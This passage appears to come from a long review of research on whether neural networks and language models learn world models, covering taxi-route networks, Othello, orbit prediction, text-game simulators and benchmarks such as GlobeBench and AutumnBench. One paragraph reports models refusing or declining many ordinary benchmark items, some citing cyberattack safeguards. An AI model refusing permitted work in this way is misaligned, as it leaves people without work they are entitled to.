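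The result held up when Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a new network on the shortest routes and got a compression precision of 0.108. They then trained others to predict up to eight moves ahead, with an extra penalty that kept each long-range prediction close to the activations the network would have after making the intervening moves. This raised the average cosine similarity between activations for different routes to the same state from 0.69 to 0.85. But compression precision rose only to 0.143, and with 1 percent detours, the share of valid routes rose only from 69.2 to 73.3 percent.

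### How strict the tests are

The random-walk network scored only 0.50 for compression even though it had seen a wide variety of routes, partly because the test is very strict. If the 30 sampled continuations have 30 moves each, the researchers compare 900 probabilities with the threshold, and a single failure gives a score of 0. A network that failed less than one comparison in a thousand could still fail the test half the time. Strictness explains less of the shortest-route network's low score, which was only 0.14 even with 10 samples instead of 30.

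The scores also depend heavily on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues raised it to 10 percent, the random-walk network's compression precision fell to 0.16. When they lowered it to one in a million, compression precision rose to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network now accepted too much. The exact figure of 0.50 therefore means little, but no setting gave good scores on everything, so their conclusion that the network had not fully recovered the map stands.

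Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is arbitrary, which is one reason they searched for illegal moves in chess instead. They also set a weaker standard, under which a network must never make an illegal move but need not accept every legal one. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can be sure of learning the exact rules of a language from examples alone, even for the simple kind of language considered here, but a network that meets the weaker standard is at least theoretically possible.

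### The map inside the random-walk network

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not follow the real ones. The resulting map had streets labeled northwest that ran east and others that would need flyovers. When they added random errors to valid routes at the network's error rate, the map came out much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent and that random errors alone did not explain its mistakes.

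Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the same network's activations. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection to get a direction for it. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified the taxi's location at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections. To test whether the network used the directions, they placed the taxi one move from its destination, then subtracted the direction for its true location and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but requiring a different turn. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the right turn for the new location 93 percent of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and adding a random intersection's direction instead produced it only 8 percent of the time.

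The activations also reflect how the streets connect. The researchers added the direction for an intersection to the activations, then gave the model a legal move. For 76.6 percent of streets, the activations increased most along the direction for the correct next intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that a network with a good map can still produce bad routes because it makes errors about the taxi's location. The network packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so the directions that represent them overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection. Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to be represented by similar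 directions. The algorithm that drew the tangled map could not detect these errors because it always placed the taxi where its moves had taken it.

They also checked this explanation against the compression test. In all 146 pairs of histories they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both histories gave the correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the histories, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the score in the original test from 0.524 to 0.691 and the success rate in a severe detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. These gains support the explanation, but most of the failures remained, so either the repair was incomplete or the failures also have another cause.

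So the tangled map was a poor guide to what this network had learned. The difference wouldn't matter to a passenger, because a taxi that loses track of its location gets lost even with a good map. Beckmann and colleagues also found that smaller networks trained on random walks navigated better than the large one, although their maps were only about as good as the large network's.

For the networks trained on shortest routes, the two groups largely agree. In the first of these networks, only 12.7 percent of intersections met the same 90 percent standard. This is compatible with the probe accuracy of 0.91, which is an average over positions in test rides, and those rides presumably pass through busy intersections far more often than quiet ones. The traffic version did little better, at 17.1 percent, despite having ten times as many training routes, so the variety of the routes seems to matter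 more than their number.

### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on random games had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. Both completed games without an illegal move when the researchers didn't interfere. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves with random legal ones, the network trained on random games still completed 97 percent of its games without an illegal move, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5 percent.

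This comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because there were far more random games than championship ones. The compression score of 0.00 may also partly reflect a flaw in the test. Karvonen's chess networks inferred the players' skill from their moves, as a good predictor of human games should. Two openings that reach the same board may come from players of different strength, in which case even an ideal predictor would expect different continuations. The collapse under detours is harder to explain this way, since the rules of Othello don't depend on who is playing.

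Performing well despite detours is also weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem. Balogh and Jelasity tested a chess network trained on 10 million random games against an opponent that always played the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The network made an illegal move in 52 percent of these games. Random play by the opponent led to illegal moves in more games than this, and searching for moves that would draw an illegal reply did so in far more.

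### What a network carries over to a new task

These tests all concern the task the network was trained on. A world model is appealing largely because it should help with other tasks too. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for this difference with an "inductive bias probe". An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of generalizing from limited data over others.

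The procedure is to invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, train the network on a few examples, and see how it generalizes. Suppose we label each square of the corridor 0 or 1 by flipping a coin, and train the network on some labeled histories. If it generalizes by square, it should give the same answer for R and RRL, even if it was trained on only one of them. Repeating this with many sets of labels gives two scores. One measures how often the network gives the same answer for histories that share a state, and the other measures how often it gives different answers for histories that don't. On both, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

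They ran this experiment on a corridor of five squares, with an extra token for staying put. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top-ranked moves were always legal. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from each token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This fits the evidence that transformers often work out the state from the whole history when they need it, rather than updating it after each token.

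#### Orbits without gravity

Their best-known experiment uses planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions at regular intervals. The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

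where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. After training on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

They also trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems, then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law in all five samples.

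The experiment shows that learning to predict orbits gave the network little help in learning forces. The strange formulas add little to that finding. If predictions are bad, a search for a short formula will return something odd, and the result will vary with the sample, so the formulas don't show that the network contains a law with nested cosines.

There is also a physical reason why a network trained on orbits might not learn the force law. A planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its own motion, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit around the same sun. A network can therefore predict positions without representing the planet's mass, and it cannot infer the mass from them. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training data, so that the network only had to work out the distance. They also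 tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both reveals the masses, but the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

#### Othello again

On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating move histories that lead to the same board alike, about the same as an untrained transformer (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, worse than the untrained transformer's 0.84. By these measures, learning to play Othello did not teach the transformer to group histories by the board they produce.

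Ordinary transfer tests gave a different result. The researchers trained the networks to answer three questions about the board, including whether it had more black discs than white. The table gives the transformer's accuracy.

| Question | Without Othello training | With Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Which color has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
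| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So the network had learned something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasize that network designs with better scores on their probe also did better on these questions, but they compared only five designs. The large gains from training are hard to reconcile with the probe result that training didn't help. A plausible explanation is that predicting coin-flip labels is an unusual task. The activations also encode other information, such as the latest move, and a network learning from only 100 arbitrary labels may rely on any of it. The probe would then measure how far the board dominates the activations, which is a stricter test than whether they encode the board at all.

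The network was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong one that had exactly the right legal moves. Next-token prediction rewards a network for predicting legal moves, so it makes sense that the network best learns to distinguish boards whose legal moves differ. Beckmann and colleagues' overlapping intersections show the same tendency. The researchers think this tendency is compatible with a good map, and can even make a network more reliable by limiting the damage when it confuses two places.

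### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, neighboring intervals were as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn from the data which were close together, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe on its codes for the tokens recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clusters. Without accurate positions, the network can't compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

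The intervals were too fine for the amount of data. In a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. More intervals make the learned map worse unless the data grow even faster. But very few intervals would make the predictions too coarse, so they tried giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers instead.

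This caused another problem. When the network used its own predictions as input, small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions in the training histories, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong input. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best network that used tokens.

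The network still had not learned Newton's method. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the whole history and continue along it, much as Kepler would have done. Liu and colleagues then limited it to the two latest positions, which is all that Newton's laws require if the time step is short. The probes then recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the ellipse with only about 0.9. The longer context gave better predictions, so the training task did not favor Newton's method.

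These experiments use a much simpler world than the original. There is one planet, its sun always has the same mass, and the positions are always the same interval apart, whereas Vafa and colleagues used two intervals. Because the sun's mass is fixed, the force that Liu and colleagues measured depends only on the planet's position. They also didn't train their networks to predict forces in new solar systems, so they haven't shown that the two-position network would pass the test that the original network failed.

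Finding the force in that network is also less surprising than it sounds. Without gravity, the planet would move as far in the next step as it did in the last. The difference between the position it would then reach and its real position is roughly proportional to the force, so a network that predicts the next position from the last two must produce something very like the force. In Li and colleagues' terms, the force's two components are close to being readable from the input and output together. The probes were also not paired with interventions, so they don't show how the network used the information they recovered.

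The Keplerian network may still have a world model. An ellipse and a place on it (plus a direction of travel) determine where the planet will go, just as its position and velocity do. A researcher who looked only for forces would miss this, just as the first Othello probes missed "mine" and "yours". But the Newtonian description is more useful if something changes. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer, while a Newtonian calculation would only need to add the extra force. In Andreas's terms, the Keplerian network is like an orrery. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with the underlying law would generalize to such cases, but they did not test this.

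### From small networks to chatbots

Most of these results come from small networks trained on one kind of sequence, but in 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Each model read statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state was the set of seating plans still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one possible plan. But its compression precision was only 0.21, which means that when two sets of statements left the same plans possible, it usually judged some further statement differently depending on which set it had read. The best score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights.

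The test's strictness only partly explains the result here, because the test used just five further statements for each state. If the five comparisons were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4's verdicts differed about 27 percent of the time, which is a lot for a puzzle with only six possible seating plans. But all eight models are long out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current ones.

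The closest later evidence tests whether models are consistent about concepts rather than situations. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) had models produce answers involving various concepts and then judge their own output. The incoherence score is 0 if a model's judgments always match what it produced and 1 if they are no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, so some models were almost perfectly consistent on some concepts and others were not. A model that judges a concept inconsistently does not necessarily have an inconsistent record of a situation.

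Vafa and colleagues (2025) also tested three models that reason in writing: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the missing values, and most of their answers were poor. With Newton's law, one of the ten values would have been enough to calculate the rest, because the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant along an orbit. The models could certainly have stated the law if asked, so they failed either to see that it applied or to carry out the arithmetic. The test covered only five orbits, and all three models are more than a year old.

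The Connect-4 example applies to models of any size because it shows a limit of the test. A model can produce legal or correct next steps at a high rate while encoding almost nothing about the state. The measured failure rates don't carry over to general models in the same way. A network trained only on shortest routes has seen no examples of recovering from a mistake, while the text used to train a general model contains many examples of people getting lost, noticing and turning back. A general model can also write down its estimated position and check it against the directions, which none of the Manhattan networks could do.

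The networks trained on varied data are therefore a better guide, and they did much better, though not perfectly. The random-walk network was likely to make errors once a ride had taken at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from the destination. Such positions made up 0.1 percent of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent in the test used to produce the tangled map. A similar weakness in a larger model would appear mainly in long tasks that had taken an unusual course, and a benchmark of short, typical problems would probably miss it.

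## Predicting the results of actions

Predicting the result of an action requires a transition model, p(s′ | s, a), which is the stronger sense of "world model". A taxi driver may know which intersection the taxi is at without knowing where a left turn would lead. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) notes that a world model for planning needs both a representation of states and a model of how they change. Probes and edits to activations provide evidence mostly about the representation of states.

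### What counts as evidence

A network can predict a sequence of events well without knowing what an action would do. In the earlier corridor example, a gust of wind sometimes blows the piece back a square. Suppose every training history comes from a player who can feel the wind coming and plays R only when the air is calm. R always works in these histories, so a network trained on them will predict that R leads from square 2 to square 3. The network will be right about every move the player made, but it will be wrong about what would happen if somebody played R in the wind.

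A good test therefore has to include actions that nobody in the training data would have taken. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, make this part of their definition: the model predicts how the situation would change if an agent took a given action, which an ordinary chatbot reply does not do. One remedy is to train on random behavior. The STRIPS paper trains its networks on random walks that include actions the rules do not allow. (STRIPS is an old planning language that describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what it changes.)

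The predictions also have to stay accurate over several steps, because a planner uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a chain of 30 predictions is entirely right only 74 percent of the time, if errors never cancel out. The predictions should also be accurate in places that were not in the training data, since otherwise the network may have memorized the results.

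### Whether every language model already qualifies

None of this testing is necessary if appending a token to the text counts as an action, as Dubois proposes. The transition is then

T(s, a) = s · a

where the dot means "followed by". Dubois concludes that world models are a generalization of language models rather than a rival to them.

In the corridor, if the state is the text RR and the action is R, the transition function T returns RRR. That answer is correct whatever the rules of the corridor are, even if R moves the piece to the left or there is no piece, so T contains no information about the corridor.

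Dubois also argues that LeCun confuses a model's interface with its representation. On this view, the tokens are only the interface, and the state of the world is in the activations. This is right about Othello-GPT, but it changes the meaning of "state" partway through the argument. If the state is the board in the activations, then appending a token is no longer the transition, and the argument needs evidence that the network can compute the board that would follow from a proposed move.

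A better argument for language models starts from texts that record both actions and results. In the transcript of a text adventure, the player types a command and the game prints a reply. Let h be the transcript so far, a the command, and o₁, o₂, …, oₙ the tokens of the reply. A language model gives the whole reply the probability

P(o | h, a) = P(o₁ | h, a) × P(o₂ | h, a, o₁) × … × P(oₙ | h, a, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

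This is a claim about the game, and it can be wrong. It also comes from the part of the model that Dubois calls the policy. The same next-token probabilities act as a policy when the next words are the player's and as a transition model when the next words are the game's. Dubois touches on this when he notes that a language model is both a simulator and an agent.

A game's reply usually describes only part of the state. For example, "You arrive at the side table" leaves out what is in the closed drawer. Still, we can measure whether a language model can predict the replies.

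### Predicting the next screen of a text game

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) had models predict how each action changes the state of a text game. Such tests mostly covered one step at a time. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both single steps and long sequences in five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop), and calls to software tools (StableToolBench).

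In the one-step test, a model reads a real history and an action, then predicts the environment's reply and whether the task is now complete. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real answer exactly. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for two chatbot models, with and without three worked examples in the prompt, and for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained further on tens of thousands of recorded sessions.

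| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on sessions | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

Three examples can't teach a model much physics or housekeeping, so the large gains from them suggest that many of the earlier failures were errors in wording. The scores without examples probably understate the models' knowledge of the environments. The trained model's results also need a caveat, because in ALFWorld and SciWorld it received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see. Predicting the reply there mostly required applying fixed rules to a known situation. In WebShop it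 had to predict which products a search would return, which reasoning alone can't fully determine.

To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues had an agent carry out a whole task inside the trained model, with the model writing every reply. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. In WebShop, for example, GPT-4o completed 29.4 percent of tasks when working directly in the real environment, and its replayed actions succeeded 16.5 percent of the time, for a ratio of 0.56. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. When the simulation started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio in WebShop rose to nearly 1.

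So errors did not accumulate much in the environments with fixed rules. The success rates also stayed close to the real ones in ALFWorld homes with new layouts and room types, which is evidence against memorization.

The windy-corridor problem also appeared here. The training sessions all came from GPT-4o, and the simulation was less reliable for weaker agents, which often took actions that GPT-4o would not have taken. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 when the training sessions came only from GPT-4o and 0.81 when they came from four different agents. GPT-4o-mini completes only about 13 percent of these tasks, so its ratio is based on few successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75 with the mixed data, but the average ratio for the four agents whose sessions were in neither training set rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

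Li and colleagues also found that such a model can help an agent. In WebShop, a wrong purchase is final because checking out ends the task, so they let agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulation predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent, while GPT-5's rose only from 51.0 to 53.3 percent. Allowing 50 checks was often worse than allowing a few. Simulated sessions were about as useful as real ones for training a new agent.

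These results show that a language model can become a good transition model for a particular environment when trained on it. They are weaker evidence about what a chatbot can predict without such training, and the chatbots in the table are more than a year old.

### When an accurate prediction misleads

In one-step tests, the trained model matched WebShop's replies more often than TextWorld's, but plans made inside the model held up much better when replayed in TextWorld. One reason is that TextWorld's tasks are easy. Another is that the same situation in TextWorld can have several correct descriptions, so many of the mismatches there are harmless, whereas a small mismatch in WebShop can ruin a purchase.

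Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, measured this directly by altering real states in two ways. The first version left out irrelevant content, such as products the agent did not want. The second left out only the item the agent needed for its next action. Common measures of text similarity scored the second version higher because more of its words were unchanged. BERTScore, for example, gave it 0.97 and the first version 0.86. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also wrongly favored the second version.

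They propose comparing what an agent would do instead. A fixed reference agent reads the predicted state and computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the action that really came next. It does the same for the real state. The model's reward is

R = −|ℓ(predicted) − ℓ(real)|

The reward is highest, at zero, when the action is equally likely either way. A prediction loses points if it makes success look too easy or if it hides the target.

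Training on this reward barely changed the share of exact matches in WebShop, which went from 79.05 to 79.19 percent, but it made the simulation more useful. Of the tasks that GPT-4o completed in the real shop, the share that it also completed with actions chosen in the simulation rose from 76 to 84 percent. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, this share rose from 34.5 to 48.3 percent, though for GPT-5 it rose by only one point. So two transition models can have almost the same one-step accuracy and still differ in whether an agent can safely plan with them. The drawback is that the reward depends on the reference agent, so a model could score well by getting right only the details that this agent notices.

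### GlobeBench

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models without training them on the environments. Its 1,632 items come from software, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and customer service dialogues. Each item gives a model the history of a session and a final action, and the model must predict the result. The correct answer comes from running that action in a fixed software environment. For 955 of the items, the environment is a simulator that follows rules Saban and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of 20 models, with 49.57 percent, compared with 28.13 percent for Grok 4.6. For 631 of the items, no model gave the correct answer.

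Some of the failures are easy to understand. In one game, a player tried to craft an object, and Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would succeed. This would normally be a sensible guess, but the player had already used up a crafting quota set eleven turns earlier, so the attempt failed. Thirteen of the 20 models got this item right.

#### A worked item

A harder item comes from a simulated business system. Each resource in the system has a status and a hidden number called its capability, c. People can ask to change a resource's status. The system allows this if the request's sponsors have enough votes between them and if the resource has the status that the request expects. The first message in the session gives the rules:

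votes of sponsor p = 1 + ((c + 17p + 13n) mod 5)

status = (c + v) mod 4

Here n is the resource's number, v is its version, and "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5. Status 0 means provisioned, 1 active, 2 suspended and 3 retired. The request concerns resource 33, at version 60. It lists the resource's expected status as active, and it needs five votes from sponsors 11, 2 and 16.

All that is missing is c. The session set it to 819 near the beginning and then changed it 48 times over hundreds of turns. The system never displays the value, and reports only whether it applied or ignored each change. Anyone who follows all the changes correctly ends up with c = 89. The rest is arithmetic:

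1. Sponsor 11: 89 + 187 + 429 = 705, remainder 0, so one vote.
2. Sponsor 2: 89 + 34 + 429 = 552, remainder 2, so three votes.
3. Sponsor 16: 89 + 272 + 429 = 790, remainder 0, so one vote.
4. The total is five votes, which is enough.
5. The status is 89 + 60 = 149, remainder 1, so the resource is active and the system allows the request.

GPT-6 Astra gave this answer. Grok 4.6 applied the rules correctly, but to the wrong state. It used c = 262, which gives the sponsors four, one and four votes and suspends the resource, so it predicted a refusal.

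This was the usual pattern. Of the 76 items of this kind, GPT-6 Astra solved 56, GPT-5.5 three, Grok 4.6 one, and the other 17 models none. Grok 4.6 had the right capability figure for only 4 percent of the requests, but its votes followed from its own figure about three quarters of the time. When its figure was wrong, it matched an earlier value of the same resource 31 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent by chance, which suggests that the model often missed later changes. The two senses of "world model" are hard to separate in practice, because a model that knows what an action does will still predict the wrong result if it has lost track of the situation.

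#### What the 5.1 percent figure measures

In the benchmark's best-known result, success fell from 43.5 percent when an action changed nothing to an average of 5.1 percent when its effects spread to objects not named in the action. This looks like a serious weakness in any transition model, since most actions worth planning have side effects.

But the details of the benchmark do not support this reading. Of the 977 items in the 5.1 percent group, 945 are long audits like the one above, which Saban and colleagues put in the group by construction. They measured how far the effects spread for only 24 items, by comparing the states before and after the action. The models solved 51.9 percent of those 24, a higher share than when nothing changed. Twenty-four items are too few to show that side effects are easy to predict, but the low average comes from the audits. The audit above contains 24 separate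 requests, and one wrong value fails the item. A model that got each request right 95 percent of the time, independently, would pass only 29 percent of such audits.

The models had trouble combining a long series of changes to a value that the session never displays, a task more like the five-object shuffle than like remembering a fact. Long histories alone were not a problem. When the final action changed nothing, the models did about as well if the deciding event was more than 40 turns back (45.7 percent) as if it was closer (42.6 percent).

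Models' unwillingness to attempt some items also affected the ranking. Four of Anthropic's models refused many items because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and the benchmark counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 items and got 26.35 percent overall, but it solved 45 percent of the items it answered, though it may have refused harder items than average. On the 357 items in seven of the hardest groups of audits, GPT-6 Sol declined to try 285 times, usually after little reasoning. GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 29,000 tokens on each of the same items, so Astra's success on them shows what it can work out in writing and is little evidence of how much it predicts within its activations.

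Two of the 20 models had been trained specifically to simulate environments, and both did poorly. Qwen-AgentWorld solved 14.5 percent of the items, and a model from Patronus AI, the company behind the benchmark, solved 5.2 percent. The small model trained on ALFWorld had near-perfect scores, so these results suggest that training a model to predict one set of environments does not easily produce a general simulator. However, Saban and colleagues did not test the two models before their simulation training, so it's unclear whether that training helped or hurt.

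Each item covers a single action after a correct history, so the benchmark can't measure how quickly a model's errors would accumulate if it had to simulate a whole session.

### Learning the rules by acting

In all these tests, the model receives the history of somebody else's actions. An agent in a new environment has to choose its own, and some choices teach it more than others. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built AutumnBench to test this. It has 43 small grid worlds, such as simple games and simulations of growing plants. The agent first explores a world freely, with no goal and no score, and can reset it to the starting position at any time. When it decides it is ready, it takes one of three tests in an altered version of the world or with a new objective:

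- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses which of six pictures completes the last frame.
- In change detection, one rule changes partway through, and the agent has to report when.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The agent knows in advance which kind of test it will face but not the details, so it can't practice the answer. Each world has three tests, and doing well on all of them should distinguish an agent that has learned how the world works from one that has learned only a good routine.

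Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People did better in every environment and on every kind of test. However, the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile because many paid participants made little effort, but as a result the study compares the models with good human performers rather than typical ones.

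The differences in how people and models explored are more informative than the scores. About an eighth of people's actions were resets, and another eighth were doing nothing. For every model, the two combined made up less than 7 percent of actions, and Claude never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done.

Waiting and resetting are sensible ways to learn a transition model, because finding out what an action does requires comparing its result with what would have happened otherwise. Waiting shows what the world does by itself, and resetting lets an agent try a different action from the same state. An agent that only presses keys and clicks may mistake a change that would have happened anyway for the result of its action. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that resets caused people's better scores.

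In the masked-frame test, the models also sometimes noticed that an observation contradicted a rule they had inferred earlier, but applied the rule anyway.

These five models are old, and results on a related test suggest that the gap has narrowed a great deal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions. At its launch, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

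A model can't score this well in new games by recalling their rules, so it must be learning something about how each game works while playing. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test predictions, so the scores can't show whether that knowledge is a transition model or a set of rules about which action to take in which situation. The 30-point difference between the two setups also shows how much the scores depend on the software around a model. Nobody seems to have published results for these newer models on AutumnBench's prediction tests.

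### A transition model for a robot arm

For comparison, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues at Meta built a system for a robot arm that is a transition model by design (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

They trained it in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. Parts of each clip were hidden, and the network had to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts, not their pixels. This lets it ignore things nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The second stage used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Assran and colleagues froze the part of the network that turns a picture x into a description z = E(x), and trained a new predictor P to minimize

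‖P(a, s, z) − E(x_next)‖

where s is the position of the arm and a is the action. The action consists of seven numbers: how far the gripper moves in three directions, how it turns around three axes, and how much it opens or closes. The predictor, called V-JEPA 2-AC, also sees earlier frames, and part of its training has it predict two steps ahead from its own first prediction, so that it learns to cope with its own errors. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task.

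To move the arm, an operator supplies a picture of the goal. The system looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to the description of that picture:

minimize ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖

The system samples random action sequences, keeps the ones with the best predicted results, samples new ones near those, and repeats this several times. The arm carries out only the first action. Then the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again, which keeps prediction errors from building up. This is the same search that found RRRR in the corridor, but it uses descriptions of pictures instead of numbered squares.

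Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three tests that only required reaching a position, the arm came within 4 centimeters of the goal each time. They also calculated the predicted distance to the goal for a range of possible movements, and the movement with the smallest predicted distance was close to the correct one. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a system has a transition model, because the predictions cover many actions that the arm never took.

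The system could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, but only with help. Assran and colleagues gave it two extra pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. Because they had already divided the task into parts, the system had to plan only short movements.

Dubois argues that the main obstacle to models of this type is the shortage of data linking actions to results, with perhaps a billion samples available against ten trillion tokens of text. V-JEPA 2-AC suggests that the shortage may be less serious, since 62 hours of such data were enough once the network had learned from ordinary video. But that system only predicts what happens around a table-top robot arm, and can't predict anything about shops or software, where even an unreliable language model can predict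 something.

### Predicting a result and choosing an action

A language model may be able to predict what an action would do if asked, without making any such prediction when it acts. Similarly, a person can correctly answer "What happens if I leave the oven on?" and then leave it on. The benchmarks above test only the predictions that models make when asked.

In *From Word to World*, GPT-5 was the most successful of the seven agents in both ALFWorld and SciWorld, completing 91 and 68 percent of the tasks, but it was the worst at predicting the environments' replies when it had no examples. Much of the poor prediction must be due to wording, since its predictions improved so much with three examples. But the comparison shows that one can't infer how well a model acts from how well it predicts, or the reverse.

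*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tested whether teaching a model to predict makes it a better agent. The model takes part in tasks, and its sessions become training data. For each action, it reasons in writing and then predicts the next state. A separate network turns the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers, and the reward is

r = 1 if the distance between the two is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

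The model therefore gets credit for a prediction with the right meaning, even if the wording differs. It gets no feedback on whether it completed a task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed afterwards in ALFWorld and that Qwen3-8B completed afterwards in τ²-Bench, a customer service test in which the agent must use software tools.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
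| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Copying the exact text of the next state | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for predicting the next state | 32.6 | 38.8 |
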